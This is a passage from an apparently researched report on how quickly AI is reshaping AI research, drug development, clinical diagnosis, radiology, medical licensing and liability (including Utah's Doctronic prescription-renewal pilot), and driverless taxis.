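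### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, even though one would expect the largest effect at an AI company, where programmers use the newest models to build the next ones. Agents had taken over some parts of the work, but according to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

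In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

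Both accounts could be right. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress wasn't accelerating. The situation may also have changed between October and November. The report is better evidence, though, because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement and was describing products his company sells. Frequent releases don't measure progress either, since a company can launch four smaller models instead of one big one.

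Anthropic's case looks different. METR studied the company from the inside in October 2026 and estimated that its models' capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

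Simple arithmetic shows how AI can write most of the code but speed up progress only a little. Suppose coding takes a share *c* of a team's time and AI makes it *s* times faster. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*s*) times as fast. If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team could only double its speed, because deciding what to build, checking the work and waiting for experiments to run would take as long as before. The formula assumes AI does nothing for the other half of the work, but agents already review and test code, so the maximum speedup can be higher. It also assumes the team keeps doing the same mix of work, whereas the Bun rewrite only became worth doing once writing code took little effort.

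### What carries over to regulated sectors

Software suggests how long adoption takes when law and physical capital pose few obstacles. Copilot came out in 2021, and in 2025 researchers still disagreed about whether such tools made experienced programmers faster. That delay of several years is far shorter than the forty-year lag of factory electrification. It may not be a minimum for other sectors, because the early tools were weak and part of the delay was a wait for better models. A hospital or a builder that starts in 2027 can use agents that programmers did not have in 2021, so it might adopt AI for office work faster than programmers adopted it.

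Regulated sectors have plenty of work that consists of text or code, such as hospital billing, engineering drawings for a bridge and control software for a warehouse robot. Firms can often check this work before it affects anyone, so I expect AI to spread through it at closer to the speed of software development, although rules on privacy and signatures will slow some of it.

The two rewrites were possible because the code could be tested quickly and corrected easily, which is not true of the physical tasks. Bun's agents could fail thousands of times in a day and lose only computing time, and Sumner could repair 19 faults after he had merged the code. No test suite with a million checks exists for a new drug or a house foundation. A drug company learns about a side effect by giving the drug to people over months, and it cannot return a patient to their condition before treatment.

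The case is also silent on how long legal obstacles last, because programmers had hardly any to remove.

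## New medicines and clinical trials

AI has made it easier to find promising molecules for new medicines, but most of the time needed to bring a medicine to market comes after that step. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that AI does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine helps patients at the right dose.

### From target to sale

Drug development usually starts with a target, most often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for molecules that bind to the target, adjust the best ones and test them in cells and animals. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test its candidate in people. These trials normally run in three phases, and if the results are good, the company applies for approval.

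The table's figures for the three phases are from the FDA, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The review length is from pharmaphorum's *Makary*.

| Stage | Usual length | Share that moves on | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Up to about 5 years | Most molecules fail | Laboratory work and computing, which AI speeds up |
| Phase I: safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Patients' bodies |
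| Phase II: first signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Patients' bodies and recruitment |
| Phase III: comparison with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% | Patients' bodies and recruitment |
| FDA review | 10 to 12 months | Most applications succeed | Officials' reading and analysis, which AI may speed up |

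The five-year figure for discovery comes from subtracting the other stages from the total. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) says the whole path takes up to 15 years. Schiller testified to the US Senate's health committee that the time from the start of Phase I to the FDA application averages nine years. The FDA's review adds about one more. Since 15 years is an upper figure, many drugs spend less than five in discovery.

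Costs are harder to divide by stage. Bilodeau puts the total at $2.6 billion, while Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, puts it at around $2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) gives a figure of more than $1 billion for the clinical trials alone. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), says the largest costs are in Phases II and III.

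Multiplying the FDA's pass rates gives about six approvals for every 100 candidates that enter Phase I. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate 8 to 12. They also report that AI may cut the time needed to find a target and a first promising molecule by 30 to 70%, but that the odds of approval have stayed about the same.

### Why trials take so long

Some of the delay comes from waiting for a drug's effect on the disease to become measurable. Psoriasis is visible on the skin, and trials of a new psoriasis pill could measure its effect after 16 weeks. Scarring of the lungs progresses more slowly, so a current trial of a drug to treat it gives each patient a year of treatment. A drug meant to slow dementia may need an even longer trial. As Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D*, more computing power cannot make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

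Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for a treatment's benefit to appear by using a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that changes before the patient feels any different. But they first have to show that the early change predicts the later benefit, which requires following patients until both have happened. Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck, recalls that his colleagues wanted a lot of evidence before they would stop a project because of one. It is even harder to persuade a regulator to accept a biomarker in place of the outcome itself.

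The law adds to this by requiring proof. By default, the FDA has asked for at least two trials, and a company can't sell its drug in the meantime even if the first results look excellent. In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (2026), Tobolowsky and Valentine, two lawyers who advise drug companies, list ways the FDA could ask for less evidence. For example, it could accept earlier signs of benefit in diseases that progress slowly, or base its decisions on less data where that is justified. Such changes could save years, but doctors would know less about the drugs they prescribe.

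Administration takes up much of the rest. In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told reporters that 45% of the time between a Phase I trial and the application is "dead time", according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). Healthcare Brew's *Experts are cautiously excited about ‘real-time’ FDA clinical trials* reports that he meant periods when no trial is running and staff are doing paperwork. After each phase, companies collect the data, enter it by hand into several systems, analyse it and package it for the regulator.

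The figure is plausible. If 45% of Schiller's nine years is dead time, the trials themselves take about five years, which is within the FDA's combined range of two to six and a half years for the three phases. Not all of the dead time is necessarily wasted. Tobolowsky and Valentine write that cleaning and analysing data is crucial, and that they have often seen raw data mislead because of recording errors or because something else had happened to the patients. They also defend the meetings with FDA staff between phases, which in their experience have rescued projects after a bad first response.

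How long recruitment takes depends partly on the law, which influences how many patients a trial needs, partly on the disease, which limits how many there are, and partly on administration, which affects how quickly hospitals can start enrolling them. Recruitment can take longer than the treatment. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma, dosed its first Phase III patient in January 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, its two trials need 786 people each and are due to be fully enrolled in the first half of 2028.

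### How much time AI could save

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover, nine years to get from the first trial to an application and one year to review. If AI cut discovery to almost nothing, the total would fall from 15 years to about 10. Also removing all of the dead time, which is 45% of the nine years, would save about four more years and bring the total to about six.

About 67% of drug candidates currently fail in Phase II. If better candidates halved that failure rate, the pass rate would rise from 33% to about 66% and roughly twice as many drugs would reach the market, but each one would still take six years to get there.

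| Assumption | Discovery | First trial to application | Review | Total | Approvals per 100 candidates entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 9 years | 1 year | 15 years | 6 |
| AI cuts discovery to almost nothing | 0 | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years | 6 |
| It also removes the dead time | 0 | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | 6 |
| Better candidates also halve Phase II failures | 0 | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | 13 |

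The last column assumes the middle of the FDA's range for Phase III and that every drug that passes Phase III is approved. The five years assumed for discovery affect only the first row's total, which would be 12 years today if discovery took two. If an AI model designed a molecule in December 2026, it would therefore reach pharmacies around the end of 2036 at the current pace, or around the end of 2032 if all the dead time were eliminated.

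A faster review would help less. In 2025 Makary proposed that companies submit most of an application while the last trial is still running, so the FDA could decide within one or two months of the results. Cutting the review to two months would shorten the six years to a little over five. Any larger reduction has to come from the trials, by enrolling patients faster, following them for less time or doing without some of the evidence.

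The higher success rate would still halve the number of candidates a company needs for one approval, from about 16 to about eight. Shaywitz and his co-authors compared equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success across drug development, and found that raising the chance of clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect.

But better candidates would also mean more Phase III trials, which are the largest kind. At today's pass rates, 23 of every 100 candidates that enter Phase I go on to Phase III. If half as many failed in Phase II, 47 would. If AI also doubled the number of candidates, companies would need four times as many Phase III trials, with no more patients with a given disease than before.

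Companies tend to pursue the same ideas, so competition for patients could be worse than it looks from the totals. Shaywitz cites an analysis in which Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Many of those drugs need trials in similar patients.

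Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025), predicts that companies will announce computer-validated drugs in batches towards the end of this decade. He expects the FDA's backlog to reach a record while Americans feel no benefit, though he thinks regulators will eventually change the rules. The backlog could form earlier than he suggests, at the clinical trial stage, because a drug has to finish its trials before the FDA can consider approving it.

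### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Rentosertib is one of the strongest examples of such a drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars and stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

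Xu and colleagues published the Phase IIa trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a test of safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. AIAIAI.FYI reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. However, only 18 patients took the highest dose, and the margins of error for the two averages overlapped. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that lasts years. The result justified a larger trial but could not establish that the drug works.

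That larger trial began in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, 37 months after the first dose. Most of that time will go on recruiting patients and completing the analysis. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well.

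Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. The FDA is giving it a priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, though the target was already known. If the FDA approves it, some journalists will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, would not describe it as the first AI drug to win approval, given that the compound dates from 2020. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI has to do for a drug to qualify. For the question of delay, the timeline matters more than the label. Counting from Tummino's date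 of 2020, the drug will have taken about seven years to get from identification to a decision, despite good results and a disease that responds quickly.

Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial. Recursion, another AI drug company, had disappointing results with its lead drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain and a setback with a drug for a genetic tumour disease, PharmaVoice reports. It then cut back its projects. Recursion's drug for a condition that causes hundreds of growths in the bowel has done better, reducing the growths by a median of 43% after three months. Recursion licensed that molecule from Takeda and used AI to find a new use for it.

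A few failures among AI-discovered drugs are weak evidence against AI drug discovery, since most conventional drugs fail too. Bilodeau notes that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase I, though the advantage may not last. That pattern would make sense if AI were good at designing molecules that are safe and reach their target, but no better than people at identifying which targets matter.

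Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026 and called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz says much AI work goes into finding ligands, the molecules that bind to a target, because data on them are plentiful. Databases already hold more than a million ligands, but only some thousands of drugs are on the market. To work as a drug, a ligand also has to reach the right tissue, avoid affecting other proteins and help the patient. Koller similarly argues that AI is getting good at designing molecules for targets, but that these are often the wrong targets.

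Primack and Rychlewski point out that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, yet very few of the companies' medicines have got beyond Phase II. This is partly because trials take years. A candidate that entered Phase I in 2021 would, on average, not reach an FDA application until 2030. The record is therefore weak evidence about today's models. They could be much better at choosing targets than the software of 2020, but no one will know until drugs developed with them have gone through the same trials.

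### Can regulators speed up trials?

The FDA has begun to change some of the procedures that cause delay. On 28 April 2026 it announced two "real-time" trials, in which its reviewers can see selected results, such as a hospitalisation or a shrinking tumour, through the cloud without waiting for the company's report. AstraZeneca is running one, a Phase II trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen is running the other, a Phase Ib trial in small cell lung cancer. By the time of the announcement, the FDA had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, so the technology works at least on a small scale.

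The aim is to run the phases as one continuous trial without a gap between them. If a company and the FDA can both see by June that a dose is safe, they do not have to spend the rest of the year preparing for Phase II. However, watching results continuously can produce false positives. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in a single final test, that chance rises to about 14% when researchers test the data five times at equal intervals and stop at the first good result. Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each test. Tobolowsky and Valentine also ask how the FDA could discuss what it sees with a company that is not supposed to know the results yet.

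The wider pilot has moved more slowly. The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August, but in May the FDA (2026) extended the public comment period by a month, to 29 June, after someone asked for more time. Companies and academics wanted the agency to clarify the pilot's purpose and how it would measure success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Schell's November rundown of federal initiatives, *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, mentions the two trials and the request for comments but no chosen participants. He adds that nobody has yet shown that real-time reporting shortens development by much.

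Two other programmes did start. In September the FDA opened a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Two weeks later the US health department launched SURPASS, a five-year programme to fund trials without separate phases. Its manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens there was no reason the programme could not aim to cut timelines by half or more. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* that the department is also considering ending the traditional phased system.

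These reforms have continued despite changes in FDA leadership. Makary resigned in May, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, is now leaving too. At the end of November the administration named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026). A company planning a nine-year programme has to consider whether a pilot that starts under one commissioner will continue under later ones.

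### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that drug development can go much faster. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December. FDA officials have since cited Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, as a model for cutting the last stage of approval to weeks, according to Slashdot's *FDA To Use AI In Drug Approvals To 'Radically Increase Efficiency'*.

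Scientists had a head start because they had worked on messenger RNA, the technology in the Pfizer vaccine, for decades and knew from research on related coronaviruses which protein to target. Pfizer combined trial phases that companies usually run one after another. Governments also removed much of the financial risk. Days before Pfizer's large trial began in July, the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded, and it paid other companies to expand production before they had results.

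The emergency rules set a lower standard of evidence than normal approval, and the FDA asked for a median of only two months of follow-up after the second dose. But the lower standard explains only part of the speed. The vaccine received full approval in August 2021, 16 months after the first volunteers received it, while an average drug takes nine years just to reach an application.

The trial produced a clear result quickly because Covid-19 was spreading fast. About 43,000 people took part, and within four months 170 of them had caught the disease, 162 on the placebo and 8 on the vaccine. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to record as many cases.

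Companies could overlap phases for other drugs, and regulators could review data as it arrives, if someone pays for the extra staff and accepts that some of the preparation will be wasted. But governments are unlikely to order 100 million doses of every experimental drug, and no trial for an ordinary disease will recruit tens of thousands of volunteers within months. Overlapping phases could save a lot of time for a psoriasis drug, whose benefit shows in 16 weeks, although regulators would still want longer safety data because patients may take it for years. It would not shorten the year for which patients in the rentosertib trial have to take their pills.

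## Doctors, licences and malpractice

Doctors diagnose patients mostly by reasoning from information, which AI can do in minutes, whereas a drug company can't know whether a new medicine works until patients have taken it for weeks or months. In several recent tests, AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did. But in American clinics, a licensed person still has to approve nearly every medical decision.

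### From simulated cases to hospitals

On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses what to ask about the patient's history, then orders tests and revises its possible diagnoses as the results arrive. Most earlier medical AI received all the information at once.

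The researchers used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency admissions, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Doctors and AI started each case with a little information and had to request the rest. One AI system answered their questions from the original record, and another compared their final diagnosis with the documented one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the paper, specifies that the first system revealed a finding, such as a blood test result, only if someone asked for it.

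| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The first row overstates the difference to expect in ordinary practice. Journals publish such cases because they are unusual, and a generalist who met one in a hospital would normally call a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. The emergency cases are a better guide, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points.

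The simulation also used no real patients, who can forget when the pain started or not mention how much they drink. The simulated patients answered from a record that a clinician had already organised. Nobody had to notice that a patient looked grey or press on a sore abdomen. Because no patients were treated, the study can't show whether MAI-DxO would make people healthier.

A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, came closer to medical practice by using real emergency patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed the doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained their symptoms. But The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did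 better than ER doctors* points out that this model also worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and gestures that doctors use.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. It has not given a start date. There is good evidence that AI can diagnose from a well-written record, but until the results of such studies are available, there is much less evidence on whether it can produce that record by talking to a sick person.

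### Radiology since 2016

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have worked alongside capable AI for longer than most of their colleagues. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", as he expected the technology to outperform them within five years. His prediction gained some support in 2017, when researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

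Hospitals kept hiring radiologists even though the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, though most of that increase was inflation. Training takes about five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2016, as Geoffrey Hinton advised, hardly any new radiologists would have qualified since 2021.

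Mousa's first explanation is that the models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Most detect one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, which may have different equipment or kinds of patients. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

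Doctors also behave differently when software helps them. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68%. Many seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. By 2010 American clinics were using such software on about 74% of mammograms, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid $7 extra for each mammogram read with it. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers.

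Newer evidence has weakened this explanation more than the others. The mammography software dates from the 1990s, and MASAI, a large Swedish trial of a modern system, had much better results. Among more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Standard screening in Sweden uses two readers, and the AI selected the low-risk scans that needed only one, so a person still looked at every scan.

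Mousa's second explanation is that regulators and insurers want a human to read the scans. A company that sells software to assist radiologists only has to show the FDA that the software performs as well as similar products already on the market. If the software is to work alone, the company must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurry one. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one of them, Berkley, offers a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". These rules are enough to explain why hospitals don't let software sign reports. But they can't explain why only about 48% of radiologists in a 2024 study used AI at all, because they don't stop a radiologist from using it as an assistant.

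Mousa's third explanation is that radiologists also do other work. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpretation, a department could handle the same number of scans with about two thirds of its radiologists, so this explanation is too weak on its own. It is even weaker for radiologists who work remotely. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now read scans from home and hardly ever speak to a patient.

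The fourth factor is demand, which can grow when scans are read faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. No one was laid off. Doctors got results in half the time and ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. A similar increase today would use up all the time saved by automating interpretation, which takes 36% of radiologists' time, because automating it would let them handle only about 56% more scans. However, scanners also improved in those years, so faster reading probably caused only part of the growth, and insurers could refuse to pay for another such increase.

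If Congress and the states allowed software to sign radiology reports, radiologists' other duties and the demand for more scans would remain. Hospitals would still need to test each model on their own patients, though better models could make that quicker. Insurers could keep their exclusions until they had enough claims to set a price. The change would matter most to radiologists who only read scans, because the law protects their jobs more than the other obstacles do.

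### Who signs, who is sued and who insures

In the United States each state decides who may practise medicine, and only a person can qualify. A doctor gets a licence after medical school, supervised training and examinations, and a state board can take it away. Practising without one is a crime. The easiest way for a hospital to use AI is therefore to give it to a licensed clinician, who checks and signs its output. This checking limits how much time AI can save. If a doctor needs three minutes to check a decision that the software made in one second, the hospital can make at most 20 such decisions per doctor per hour.

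The signature also determines whom a patient can sue. Suppose an AI model misses a tumour and the radiologist signs the report. To win a malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague and thereby caused harm. The radiologist cannot use the software's mistake as a defence. If the software had marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed the warning, the patient's lawyer would have a written record of it.

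Malpractice law compares a doctor's work with what a competent colleague would have done, and that standard can change. Once most radiologists use AI, a court may decide that working without it is negligent. The law now discourages hospitals from letting AI work alone, but it could then push doctors who don't yet use AI to adopt it as an assistant.

If no radiologist reads the scan, a court has no doctor whose conduct it can compare with that of a colleague. The patient could sue the hospital for choosing bad software, or sue the software's maker under product liability law, but courts have heard few such cases. Insurers also worry about the size of the claims, because a faulty update could make the software miss the same kind of tumour in thousands of people before anyone noticed, whereas a careless radiologist harms only their own patients.

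Some manufacturers solve this by accepting the risk themselves. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and the FDA allows it to work without a doctor. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, compensates clinics for harm from the system's errors as long as they follow the label. The label limits use to adults with no earlier diagnosis of this damage, and the photographs must be sharp. A company can accept the risk for one disease and one kind of image, but doing so would be much riskier for a system like MAI-DxO, which may have to diagnose any disease.

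### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has tried suspending its rules for one company, the start-up Doctronic. A 2024 law created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox for firms testing AI. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose system would be the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

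Patients can use the system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It asks about side effects and allergies, looks for interactions with other drugs and checks that the medicine still works. If anything is unclear, it must refer the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment. It covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, excluding controlled substances, injections and anything that requires regular laboratory tests.

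The state planned three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check just 10% of cases.

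In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. Some reports give 97% instead, the share that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals justified and 31% too cautious.

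So out of 100 requests, the AI would renew 72, and in about two of those neither doctor would find the renewal appropriate. It would send about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily. That is a reasonable balance for a new system, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a patient's fainting spells, the doctors would not have known about them either.

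The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal. It also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

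Critics have also pointed out that the AI usually sees only which drugs a patient has collected, not test results or doctors' notes. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials concede that the missing information matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. But they note that busy clinics often approve refills with little review, and that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. They estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no regular primary care provider, so strictly requiring full records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. They recommend that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records but still serve those who decline.

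In the same memorandum, officials sought stricter rules for some drugs. They wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the pilot and to have the AI ask patients about bleeding before renewing a blood thinner. The board's objection did not stop the pilot, but doctors' criticism influenced its terms.

Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI itself, which was very unusual. Its terms of service, however, told users that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that no doctor–patient relationship existed. Without that relationship, a patient would struggle to prove the duty of care that a malpractice claim requires, and the insurance is of little use to a patient who can't win a claim. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the malpractice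 waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about who is accountable when an error injures someone.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The state plans to measure most of the benefits in later phases. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The AI had permission to prescribe on its own, but a doctor had authorised every renewal. If the pilot reaches its third phase and the AI still refers 28% of requests to doctors, they will handle those requests and a sample of the rest.

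Utah removed the legal obstacle within two years of passing its law, which is fast for medicine. The remaining delay comes from collecting enough evidence to trust the system, and the state started with one of the easiest tasks in medicine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing framework for AI with common standards, similar to the one for doctors. Companies would no longer have to negotiate a separate agreement in each state, but someone would first have to decide what standards an AI must meet to get a licence.

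### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many patients already consult chatbots directly. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about their health every day. Licensing laws mostly don't restrict these conversations, because the companies present their chatbots as sources of general information, like a medical encyclopedia. One exception is Illinois, which in 2025 banned companies from offering therapy by AI.

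The advice may be less useful than the test scores suggest. Researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the chatbots received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in less than 35%, no better than those who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Some users left out important symptoms, and others overlooked the right answer when the chatbot gave it. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the result supports the doubts about studies in which the patient is a written record.

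A chatbot also can't prescribe a drug or order a scan. If it tells a man that his cough could be pneumonia, he still has to see someone with a licence to get an X-ray and antibiotics. Good advice could therefore increase demand for doctors, as faster scans did for radiologists. It could also reduce demand by reassuring people who would otherwise have made an appointment.

Economic statistics would understate the benefit of medical advice from chatbots. Suppose a mother asks a free chatbot about her child's rash, learns correctly that it is harmless and cancels a $150 appointment. The family is better off, but measured health care output falls by $150. If the chatbot's advice instead gets the child to hospital in time to survive meningitis, the statistics count the hospital's bill but not the value of the child's life.

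## Driverless taxis

By September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered paid driverless rides in 14 American cities. It opened service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Engineers had been working towards driverless taxis for more than 20 years, and Waymo still accounts for only about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States.

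### From the desert races to 14 cities

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and in 2007 six completed a race through the streets of a closed air force base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which became Waymo.

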